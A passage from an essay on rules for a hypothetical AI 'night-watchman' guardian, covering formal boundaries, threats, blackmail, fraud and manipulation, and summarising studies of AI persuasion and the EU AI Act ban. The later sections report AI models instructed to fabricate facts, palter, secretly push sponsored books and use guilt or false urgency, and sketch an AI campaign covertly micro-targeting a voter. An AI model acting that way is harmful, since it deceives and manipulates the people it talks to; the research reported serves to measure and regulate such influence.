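| Variable | Critch's name | In a person, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Viscera | Organs and thoughts |
| *A* | Active boundary, which the inside mostly controls | Speech and movements |
| *P* | Passive boundary, which the outside mostly controls | What the eyes, ears and skin register |
| *E* | Environment | Everything else |

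In a person with a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Critch measures departures from this ideal with conditional mutual information. The expression *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) stands for how much learning *Y* helps you predict *X* when you already know *Z*, measured in bits. At each step,

infiltration = *I*(*V*<sub>t+1</sub>, *A*<sub>t+1</sub> ; *E*<sub>t</sub> | *V*<sub>t</sub>, *A*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>)

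exfiltration = *I*(*P*<sub>t+1</sub>, *E*<sub>t+1</sub> ; *V*<sub>t</sub> | *A*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>, *E*<sub>t</sub>)

and he then combines the steps, for example by taking an average or a maximum. Infiltration is influence that gets inside without passing through the senses. Exfiltration is influence that gets out without passing through the person's actions, as it would if someone read her mind.

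Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random every second. A woman's eyes register the colour one second later, and her brain receives it a second after that. If you know what her eyes are registering now, also knowing the lamp's present colour doesn't help you predict her next thought, so infiltration is zero. Now someone wires the lamp directly to an electrode in her brain. Her next thought then depends on the lamp's present colour whatever her eyes register, and infiltration is one bit per second. If the electrode gets the colour wrong one time in ten, infiltration falls to about 0.53 bits per second.

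*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration into a human being, and counts both murder and mind control as violations. It suggests that an AI might find people's boundaries by working out from observation what influences what, so nobody would need to tell it where each person begins and ends.

Infiltration is never exactly zero, however. Viruses get in, for example, so somebody still has to decide how much is too much. Speech is a bigger problem. The formalism rightly allows speech, like light, to carry information inward because it arrives through the senses, but lies arrive the same way. A swindler who talks a widow out of her savings causes no infiltration, so a guardian using this measure would miss most fraud. If the measure also counted what people hear, the guardian would have to forbid conversation.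 A commenter on the plain-language account similarly complained that being sure an attacker can get at you only through the normal channels "doesn't help very much."

Consent needs further rules. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He doesn't count this as a violation, because Bailey followed its own decision rule, a description of how it normally chooses what to do. But a patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it may also be choosing in her normal way. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple (davidad) says that without some protocol for consent, an overzealous guardian would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour. He wants such protocols but doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

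He also agrees that clean air, clean water and a small number of other things would need separate specifications. In his earlier remarks, collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, the night watchman aims both to prevent boundary violations and to make sure every citizen has a baseline of natural resources, which somebody would have to set.

Property is no easier, though Critch intends the definition to cover yard fences and national borders as well as cell membranes. A squatter who changes the locks maintains the boundary of a house just as the owner did, so the mathematics might identify who maintains a boundary, but not who is entitled to it. One commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue observed that property and community boundaries depend on local law and custom and "vary wildly." The formalism works best for living bodies, where the left-libertarians already had a fairly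 definite answer. That may be enough for Dalrymple, whose main concern is human survival.

### Whom the rule protects

Critch's definition also covers far too many candidates for protection, since bacteria and corporations both have boundaries. When asked whose boundaries he has in mind, Dalrymple agreed that he mainly means those of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. Deciding whose boundaries to protect is a moral choice, and small changes to it would greatly change what the guardian does.

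If a foetus counts, an abortion kills someone under the guardian's protection, and the guardian must decide whether a woman may expel someone she never agreed to carry. If it doesn't count, the guardian must protect her from anyone who tries to stop her, including her government. Either way, a large part of humanity will believe the guardian has sided with the aggressor. A commenter on Critch's post asked when a child's boundaries become complete, at ten, fifteen or twenty, and how they fade in someone who is slowly dying. These changes are gradual, but the guardian must either allow an abortion or prevent it.

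Vallentyne and colleagues give self-ownership to agents, by which they mean self-directing beings with full moral standing. Natural resources have no moral standing and are not sentient. A pig is sentient, so it isn't a natural resource, but it may not be self-directing enough to own itself. If pigs do own themselves, the guardian must close every pig farm and explain why it doesn't also protect gazelles from lions. It must instead stop activists from freeing the pigs if farmers own them. Libertarians who follow the usual theory of rights to its conclusion may even oppose laws against cruelty to animals, according to *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, and a guardian that agreed with them would have to defend a man's right to beat his dog.

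Taiwan resembles the squatter's house on a much larger scale. Beijing considers the island part of China, so it would see sending troops as more like an eviction than an invasion. If Beijing instead sent a few police officers with a warrant for a newspaper editor in Taipei, a guardian that protects states would have to decide whether Taiwan is one. If the guardian protects only individuals, the arrest would look like a kidnapping. But so would many arrests that governments make on their own undisputed territory, and a guardian that leaves ordinary policing to states can't prevent them all.

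A guardian that protects individuals must also decide how far to intervene in their communities. The same essay describes two societies imagined by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, both of which accept the non-aggression principle. In the Federation of Liberty, the authorities protect a member of an illiberal community from the other members only if that person has appointed them to do so. In the Union of Liberty, they protect all of a person's rights except those the person has expressly given up. A woman who grew up in a closed sect and has never heard of the authorities would get help only in the Union.

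### A tormented mind on a private computer

Suppose a man builds a simulated mind, runs it on a computer he bought, and every evening makes it feel that it is burning. He pays for the electricity, and the mind has never had contact with anybody else.

If the mind doesn't count, he is harming nobody, and a guardian has no reason to look at what he does with his computer. If a neighbour finds out and tries to break in and unplug it, the guardian must stop the neighbour.

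If the mind counts, this is torture, and the guardian must stop it. To do so reliably, it must know what is happening inside every computer powerful enough to run a mind. It must also know which programs can feel anything, and their output may not show this, since a game character may scream without being in pain and a mind in agony might produce no output. Protecting one more kind of being could therefore require the guardian to constantly watch private computing that it would otherwise ignore. A ban on creating such minds, like the Sysop's, would need the same surveillance.

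Critch's mathematics helps little here. The man can read and rewrite every part of the mind, and Dalrymple's partner in the dialogue says the idea of a boundary "falls apart" when someone can scan and simulate another agent in such detail. Also, if the man sends the sensation of fire through the mind's simulated skin, it arrives through the senses, so it doesn't count as infiltration.

Dalrymple has said that the night watchman's citizens may include AIs. In 2022 he also proposed that the watchman should score the world by its worst case, the citizen who suffers the greatest boundary violation or shortage of resources. If this simulated mind were a citizen, its treatment might set the score for the whole world. In that case, preventing any number of lesser assaults on human beings would not improve the score until the watchman freed the simulated mind.

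Freeing it would also be difficult. Switching off the computer might kill the mind, but leaving it on uses the man's property without his consent, and he could reasonably want the mind removed. Vallentyne and colleagues hold that self-ownership limits anyone's claim to space that other people occupy involuntarily. The mind didn't choose to occupy his memory chips, so if their principle extends to computers, part of the machine is no longer entirely his. The guardian must then decide how much electricity he owes the mind, and for how long.

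## Threats, blackmail and deceit in bargains

Suppose a guardian has a correct register of who owns everything. It must update the register as people sell things to each other, and a sale changes the owner only if the seller really agreed to it. A woman might hand over a painting herself without really agreeing to the sale, because the buyer threatened her with a knife or showed her a forged valuation. Dominiak (2024), in *Free market, blackmail, and Austro-libertarianism*, traces these two ways consent can fail back to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when they act under compulsion or out of ignorance. Every hard bargain puts pressure on someone, and no buyer knows everything about what he is buying, so the guardian needs to know how much pressure or ignorance makes a sale void.

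### Threats and offers

Most philosophers who write about threats start from Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another if he aims to stop her from doing something, tells her he will make her regret doing it, and she believes him and refrains partly for that reason. For example, a mugger tells a woman he will stab her if she keeps her purse, and she hands it over because she believes him. If she refuses, he has only attempted coercion, though a guardian would still have reason to stop him.

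Threats and offers can have the same form. A mugger will stab a woman if and only if she keeps her money, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday from her if and only if she keeps her money. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing the outcome she likes less with a baseline, the situation she would be in without the proposal. Being stabbed is worse than what normally happens to a woman who keeps her money, so the mugger is making a threat. The travel agent is making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

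Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events," but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what people ought to do. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave, the task −3, and a day with neither 0. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual and accepting leaves him 7 better off. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because refusing leaves him 10 worse off and even accepting leaves him 3 worse off.

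The owner hardly seems to be doing the slave a favour. Nozick explained this by saying that when the baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer a life without beatings. The same rule applies when the recipient prefers the usual baseline to the moral one. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but who one day demands an unpleasant favour as well. He ought not to supply the drug at all, so the moral baseline would make this an offer. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and compared with that, the dealer is threatening him. Michael Gorr's proposal to let the recipient's preferences settle every case goes too far, because most people would prefer free electricity, and a company that cuts off customers who don't pay isn't coercing them.

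Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), now the usual starting point for scholars, defines threats by a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be, which usually means the proposer would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's work of the same title illustrates this second condition. A threat to trample your flowers doesn't entitle you to give in by killing someone, but a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to give in by damaging a car.

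A guardian could hardly tell threats from offers by comparing them with what normally happens. By that test, a man who has beaten his wife every week for ten years would be making her an offer if he charged her for a week without beatings. The test would also treat some innocent people as making threats. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than usual, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

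The moral baseline has problems too. Like the definition of force, it needs a prior list of rights. It also suggests that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" isn't coercing anyone. That sounds wrong, although it would conveniently allow a guardian to warn off invaders without coercing them. And it permits some ugly bargains. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if her mother sleeps with him. If the mother has no right to his money, he is not threatening to violate her rights. Feinberg still called the offer coercive, because she has no acceptable alternative. But a guardian that blocked the offer would leave the child without treatment, since a rule against force and fraud gives it no power to make the millionaire pay.

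Perfect enforcement would also change which threats matter. A threat works only if the victim believes it, and nobody would believe a mugger if the guardian were certain to stop him. People could still threaten to do anything the guardian allows, such as resign, sue, go on strike, or tell a woman's husband about her affair.

### Blackmail

Suppose a man learns that his dentist is having an affair. He may tell her husband, and he may ask her for £5,000. If he asks for the money in return for keeping quiet, he commits the crime of blackmail. Block and McGee (1998), in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, object that each half of what he did is legal.

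Rothbard concluded that blackmail should be legal too. Dominiak explains that Rothbard derived the right to blackmail from each person's ownership of his body and his knowledge. The dentist can't complain that the blackmailer threatens her reputation, because a reputation consists of other people's thoughts, which she doesn't own. He is selling her a service, and she buys it because she values his silence at more than £5,000. Walter Block and Gary Anderson contrast this with highway robbery. A highwayman makes you choose between your money and your life, both of which you already own, whereas the dentist owns her money but not the blackmailer's silence. Wertheimer's test gives the same answer if she has no right to secrecy.

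Nozick disagreed. He asked whether the buyer is better off than if the seller had nothing to do with her. Someone who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but the dentist would be at least as well off if she had never met the blackmailer. Nozick saw that this couldn't be the whole test. If your neighbour really wants to build something hideous on his own land, you may also wish he didn't exist. Yet paying him to drop the plan is a fair deal, because he gives up something he wanted. If he drew up the plan only so that you would pay him to drop it, Nozick called the exchange unproductive. You would be no worse off if everyone knew such deals were impossible, because he would then have no reason to make the plan.

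His remedy is to limit the price of silence to what the seller gives up by keeping quiet, even if the buyer could be frightened into paying more. Suppose a biographer expects to earn £50,000 from a book with a scandalous chapter and £42,000 without it. She may charge her subject up to £8,000 to leave the chapter out, even if he is willing to pay £30,000. The dentist's blackmailer may charge nothing, because he gives up nothing by keeping quiet.

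This fits most people's sense of why blackmail is wrong, and it would discourage anyone from digging up secrets just to sell them back. It fits less well with the rest of Nozick's theory, because his state exists to stop boundary crossings and the blackmailer doesn't seem to cross one. Block and David Gordon found it difficult to see why unproductive exchanges should be banned, and an argument about fair prices doesn't really answer them. The test also depends on motive. A guardian would have to know whether the neighbour would have built the thing if nobody had been willing to pay him, and the hope of payment would give neighbours a reason to want it at least a little.

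Dominiak offers libertarians a way to forbid some blackmail without appealing to productivity. Many blackmailers are bluffing, in that they want the money but don't intend to reveal anything. A bluffer lies about his intentions to get someone's property, which Dominiak says is fraud, and Britain's Fraud Act 2006 does cover false statements about a person's state of mind. Oddly, a guardian would then have to stop the bluffer but leave alone the blackmailer who means what he threatens. Victims would also have more reason to pay, since they would know that any blackmailer the guardian hadn't stopped was sincere.

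The argument may also rule out haggling. A referee asked Dominiak about a car dealer who demands $20,000 for a car he was secretly willing to give away. Dominiak replied that the dealer's statement wouldn't normally cause the customer to pay. But a customer who knew he could have the car for nothing would have kept his $20,000, and Dominiak reasons the same way about the blackmailer's victim.

### Sign the treaty or we publish the drawings

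In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman wants the guardian to prevent a government from threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. This threat is blackmail between governments, and Neyman calls it extortion.

The American government doesn't normally publish such pictures, so the proposal is a threat when judged against what normally happens. On Wertheimer's test, whether it is a threat depends on what the other countries are entitled to. If free speech includes the right to mock a prophet, it isn't one, because refusing the deal leaves them no worse off than they ought to be. If governments ought not to insult a religion for leverage, it is a threat, but it coerces only a country that has no reasonable choice except to sign. A country that would lose a province under the treaty could reasonably refuse and put up with the drawings.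 The proposal would be allowed under Rothbard's argument, at least if a private citizen made it, and forbidden under Dominiak's only if the Americans were bluffing.

Nozick's test comes closest to Neyman's verdict. The United States would use the drawings only as leverage, so it loses nothing by not making them and may not demand anything in return. A satirical magazine that had already planned a special issue could ask to be paid for the sales it would lose by cancelling.

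A rule that forbids the drawings but allows ordinary diplomacy is much harder to write. Suppose the United States says it will stop buying a country's oil unless the country signs. Compared with what normally happens, this is as much a threat as the drawings. But if the United States had nothing to do with the country, it wouldn't be buying the oil, so on Nozick's comparison the country is merely losing a customer. A guardian that judged threats against the normal course of events would ban most economic sanctions, while one that judged them by whether they violated rights would allow nearly any pressure short of violence. The choice would matter a great deal once war was impossible, because sanctions and insults would be among the strongest weapons governments had left.

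Governments also have less definite motives than neighbours. The president may care only about the treaty, while the official who runs cultural programmes has wanted an exhibition of the drawings for years. Even a guardian that could read both minds perfectly would still have to decide whose motive counts.

### Why a ban on force does not cover fraud

Rand classed fraud as indirect force because the swindler holds goods without their owner's consent. Child (1994), in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?*, replies that this argument is either circular or false. The victim did consent, in the sense that nobody forced him. To deny that he consented, Rand has to assume that consent requires true information, which is the point she needed to prove.

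Rothbard had a more detailed argument, based on his theory of contract. In a chapter that appears as Mises Daily's *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, he holds that the law should enforce a contract only if breaking it would mean keeping someone else's property. Suppose Smith gives Jones $1,000 in return for $1,100 next year. Smith hands over the money on condition that Jones pays him the $1,100, so if Jones doesn't pay, he is keeping money he has no right to, which Rothbard calls implicit theft. A mere promise transfers no property, so an actor who agrees to appear at a theatre and then stays at home owes the owners nothing, even if they have spent heavily on publicity, unless they paid him in advance or he agreed to forfeit a sum for not turning up.

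He explains fraud in the same way. A buyer pays for a car that the seller describes as sound, but the gearbox is failing. As Dominiak reconstructs the argument, the buyer agreed to exchange his money for a sound car and didn't get one, so the seller has no title to the money. This account doesn't require a general duty to tell the truth, because the seller's wrong is keeping the money, not lying about the car.

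Child thinks that libertarian principles rule out a ban on fraud. A liar makes a proposal that his victim can examine and refuse, whereas a robber overpowers his victim's judgment and a thief who hot-wires a car at night bypasses it. In Child's example, Jack, here a competent adult, swaps his cow for beans he is told are magic, though he could have doubted the story. Libertarians hold that people are responsible for looking after themselves and that nobody may be forced to help them, so in Child's view Jack has no claim to get the cow back.

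Child argues that a libertarian who bans fraud anyway will also find it hard to stop there. Lies in politics may hurt people more than lies in shops. Even in shops, libertarians don't want the state to punish a salesman who lies about preferring the red car or about the lowest price he would take. And if the law protects Jack from his own credulity, it might as well protect customers from high prices.

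The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because being careless with something isn't the same as giving it away. If a man leaves his keys in the ignition, whoever drives off in the car doesn't become its owner. Jack was careless too, but he offered his cow in exchange for magic beans, which he never got.

Rothbard's account covers too much. Suppose the seller honestly believed that the gearbox was fine. The buyer still hasn't received a sound car, so the honest seller has no more title to the money than a liar would. The account also doesn't show which of the buyer's beliefs were conditions of the sale, so somebody has to decide. If he bought the car only because the salesman claimed to be a fellow Baptist, he may have agreed simply to buy a car, or to buy one from a Baptist.

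The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson later extended Child's question to any consent obtained by deceit, including consent to sex or to a medical trial. He wasn't convinced by the comparison with high prices, since high prices involve no deceit. But he saw a deeper difficulty. Libertarian rights forbid certain acts whatever the motive, whereas the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake depending on the speaker's intent. If libertarianism doesn't forbid deceit as such, it is unclear why deceit should invalidate consent.

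The Cato Institute's *Should Governments Criminalize Fraud?* proposes that government enforce contracts but not criminalise fraud. A buyer could then protect himself by insisting on a clause in which the seller guarantees that he is telling the truth. Child admitted that this might defeat his argument if libertarians can justify enforcing contracts, but he doubted that they can. Ferguson replies that the seller can deceive the buyer about the guarantee too, and that a second guarantee to cover the first would have the same weakness.

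Ferguson considers two repairs, the first of which appeals to consequences. The economist George Akerlof showed that a market can disappear if nothing stops sellers from passing off bad goods as good ones. That is a strong reason to forbid fraud in used-car sales, but a single lie to a lover doesn't damage any market. Ferguson prefers the second repair, which appeals to ordinary morality. On this view, consent is invalid if someone obtained it by acting immorally, even if he violated no libertarian right. A fraudulent sale is then void, and lying in general remains legal.

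This repair would require a guardian to know what ordinary morality forbids before it could tell which sales were valid. Ferguson points out that if morality requires us to help people in desperate need, a deal that exploits their need may be invalid too. The guardian would then have to judge the cases of Feinberg's millionaire and of an employer who hires starving people for very little. Ferguson adds that the state need not forbid or undo every unjust deal. But a guardian that protects property can't avoid ruling on such deals, because after each one it has to treat one of the two parties as the owner.

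### Silence, half-truths and what the guardian knows

Child distinguishes a weak fraud standard, which forbids false statements about important facts, from a strong one, which also forbids false hints and silence meant to deceive. Half-truths belong with lies. If a seller says truthfully that a builder mended the roof in spring but doesn't mention that it leaked again in June, he is using a true statement to create a false belief. The Fraud Act treats misleading statements like untrue ones.

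It is harder to judge whether merely staying silent is fraud. Child objects that a duty to volunteer facts makes the seller work for the buyer without a contract. But disclosure may take only a sentence, and the seller can avoid it by not selling. Machan, in *What Is Morally Right with Insider Trading*, counts trading on private information as fraud only where the trader already had a duty to share it, as an adviser may have to his clients. That leaves open whether strangers have such a duty to each other.

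A reader's comment under Crooked Timber's *You can't con an honest man* (2003) defends a limited duty to disclose defects, because the seller usually knows about them already and trade becomes more expensive if every buyer has to discover them alone. This seems right for houses and cars.

Requiring buyers to disclose what they have worked to find out can remove their incentive to look for it. Suppose farms sell for £200,000, and one in ten has ore underneath that makes it worth £1 million. A survey costs £50,000. If a surveyor can buy a farm with ore at the ordinary price without telling the farmer, she gains £800,000 on one survey in ten. That averages £80,000 per survey, or £30,000 after costs. If she has to tell the farmer and they split the gain equally, she averages £40,000 per survey and loses £10,000 after costs, so she stops surveying and the ore is not mined.

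A guardian might know about the ore even if nobody has surveyed the land. If one farmer sells the land to another and neither knows about the ore, neither has deceived the other, so a guardian that lets the sale proceed has not permitted a fraud. That answer depends on defining fraud by deceit. If ignorance alone spoils consent, the farmer who sold land worth a fortune for £200,000 was as ignorant as any victim of fraud, and the guardian would have to treat this sale and a great many others as void. So the guardian needs deceit in its definition, even though libertarians have trouble explaining why deceit matters.

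When a seller lies, the guardian can usually stop the fraud without physical force by telling the buyer the truth, for example that a car's gearbox is faulty. This takes so little effort that the guardian's designers might want it to correct every other mistake as well, but doing so would greatly affect trade. People who buy shares often think the seller has misjudged what the shares are worth. If the guardian told both sides everything it knew, shares would trade at roughly its own estimate, and hardly anyone would pay for research.

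A guardian that corrected only lies would interfere much less, but it would still change trade more than the wording of the rule suggests. A buyer could ask the seller whether anything was wrong with the house that she would want to know about. He couldn't lie, and if he refused to answer she would suspect the worst, so the weak standard would reveal most of what the strong one would. Each farmer could likewise ask the surveyor whether she knew anything about his land that he didn't. She would lose her profit unless refusing to answer such questions became so common that he could infer nothing from a refusal.

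## Telling persuasion from manipulation

A salesman who never lies can still flatter a customer, make her feel guilty about the afternoon he has spent on her, and keep her in the shop until she is too tired to argue. If she then buys a sofa, she has agreed to the sale without force or fraud. Many people would still say he manipulated her, meaning that he influenced her by trickery, by pressure or by getting around her judgment. If manipulation can invalidate consent as deceit does, a guardian has to recognise manipulation to decide who owns the sofa.

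### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle reviews their attempts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). In his example, Irving wants Tonya to do something and has run out of good arguments, so he might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk.

Some philosophers hold that a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. A subliminal advertisement, if it worked as people imagine, would make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. None of Irving's tactics does this, because Tonya thinks about her choice throughout. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This plausibly covers a surgeon who says that 90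 per cent of patients survive an operation because he knows fewer would agree if he said that 10 per cent die. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, since they know what she is doing and why. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would cover her, but also a man who wears a good suit to an interview.

Others define manipulation as trickery. On this view, Irving manipulates Tonya by trying to give her a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a fixation on something that hardly matters. Iago does this to Othello, partly by planting a handkerchief that Othello will misread. But if Irving sincerely threatens to end the friendship unless Tonya gives in, that is emotional blackmail, a standard example of manipulation, even though she believes nothing false.

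The trickery account also leaves open who decides whether a state of mind is faulty. A man who sincerely believes vaccines are poison, and frightens his sister out of having one, has given her a groundless fear, but he believes he has warned her. A guardian that judged him by his own beliefs would let him go ahead, while one that judged him by the facts would have to decide which fears are reasonable.

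A third group of philosophers places manipulation between argument and coercion, as pressure that is hard but possible to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him.

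Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle suggests that manipulators get people to make mistakes. Trickery produces mistaken beliefs and feelings, while pressure gets people to do what they themselves think they shouldn't. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, because he thinks acts of influence resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. We can criticise a pushy friend without a sharp boundary, but a guardian must either stop the friend or leave him alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms worth regulating.

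Sophie Gibert's view would suit a libertarian guardian best. She argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it seems wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right. If so, the guardian can enforce those other rights and ignore manipulation. But in some ugly cases, the manipulator doesn't obviously infringe any right. A carer who sulks until a lonely widow rewrites her will has neither threatened her with force nor deceived her, and the widow still owns everything she owned before.

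### How AI changes people's minds

Researchers have recently measured how well AI persuades people, and in some experiments they also checked whether it told the truth. These results make it possible to estimate how much AI influence a rule against fraud could prevent.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the largest of these projects, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade its partner to accept a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted about nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the AI moved people by 9.4 points. It was most persuasive when the researchers told it to offer plenty of facts and evidence.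 Techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further. Most of its advantage seems to have come from speed. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

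Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested truth and falsehood most directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. When allowed to lie, most models were about as persuasive arguing for the theory as against it. The researchers then told one model, GPT-4o, to use only accurate claims.

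| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to offer facts and evidence | Up from 8.3 to 10.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Giving it personal information, or training it on such information | 0.4 points more | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Telling it to make up facts | No detectable gain | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Holding it to human speed and length | 4.2 points less | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
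| Allowing only accurate claims for a conspiracy theory | Down from 11.9 to 4.6 points | Costello and colleagues |
| Allowing only accurate claims against one | No detectable loss | Costello and colleagues |

A rule against false statements would cover only the invented facts and the inaccurate claims about conspiracies. Even there, the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points overstates the rule's effect. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where GPT-4o had to stick to the truth, it failed to argue for the conspiracy, often because it presented the facts and argued the other side. Where it kept arguing for the conspiracy, it retained 64 per cent of its effect. So a persuader determined to spread a false belief would lose a little over a third of its influence if it could say only true things. A more capable AI would presumably choose true claims more effectively and lose less.

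Costello and colleagues call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering." For example, a chatbot arguing that aircraft spray chemicals to control the population could truthfully say that the US Army secretly released particles over American cities in the 1950s, but leave out that those tests have nothing to do with the trails behind airliners.

The evidence on invented facts is weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much. But across their experiments, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than a cause of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with people's sense that their partner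 had lied. The truth may have some natural advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 71 per cent when they argued against it, though most of that gap came from people's first encounter.

Banning a list of manipulative tactics would not help much either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to an AI told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to an AI that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone, and a control group read cards. In the policy conversations, the AI told to manipulate used such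 tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies, against 8.8 per cent for the other, but it did not change more minds, though it was more effective on some measures in finance and health. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, with 233 people, which likewise found that an AI with a hidden aim could sway people as well without special psychological tactics as with them.

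Researchers disagree about whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists experiments in which tailored messages beat generic ones, including one where GPT-4 outperformed human debaters after receiving demographic details about its opponents. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), tailored messages did not clearly beat a generic one. These experiments mostly gave the AI a handful of facts about a stranger, so they can't show how persuasive an assistant could be after reading someone's messages for ten years.

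### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission had proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. Amendments by the European Parliament added the rest, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

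Using such a technique doesn't by itself break the law. The system must also aim to distort someone's behaviour, or actually do so, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. This must lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that all the conditions must hold together.

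The Commission's guidelines, which *Prohibited AI practices* from the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as non-binding, define manipulative and deceptive techniques. Manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information to similar effect. Personalising an advertisement doesn't in itself make it manipulative. These definitions rest on autonomy, and philosophers dispute whether nagging or a well-chosen statistic undermines it, so the requirement of significant harm has to exclude most of the doubtful cases.

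The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate. This seems to conflict with the word "purposefully", but it is sensible, because a program that tries thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention could arrive at tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

The harm requirement excludes a lot of hidden steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time. Those who used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books chose one 61.2 per cent of the time, and fewer than one in four of them noticed any bias.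 The EU ban would probably not apply, since nobody suffers significant harm by reading a different book. A guardian that protected consent without a harm requirement would have to rule on every one of those choices.

### One voter under four rules

Ruth is a retired bus driver who usually votes for the sitting member of parliament. The challenger's campaign uses an AI that has data on her, including her public posts and her husband's fourteen-month wait for a new hip. The AI tests 5,000 messages on a simulation of her and sends her the twenty that work best. All twenty give accurate figures about local hospitals in the dry tone she likes, and they arrive on evenings when she has been visiting her husband. Ruth changes her vote, though none of the messages mentions that the challenger would close her old bus route.

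The EU's manipulation ban would probably allow this, because voting for the challenger is hardly a significant harm. However, separate EU rules on political advertising restrict using personal data to target her.

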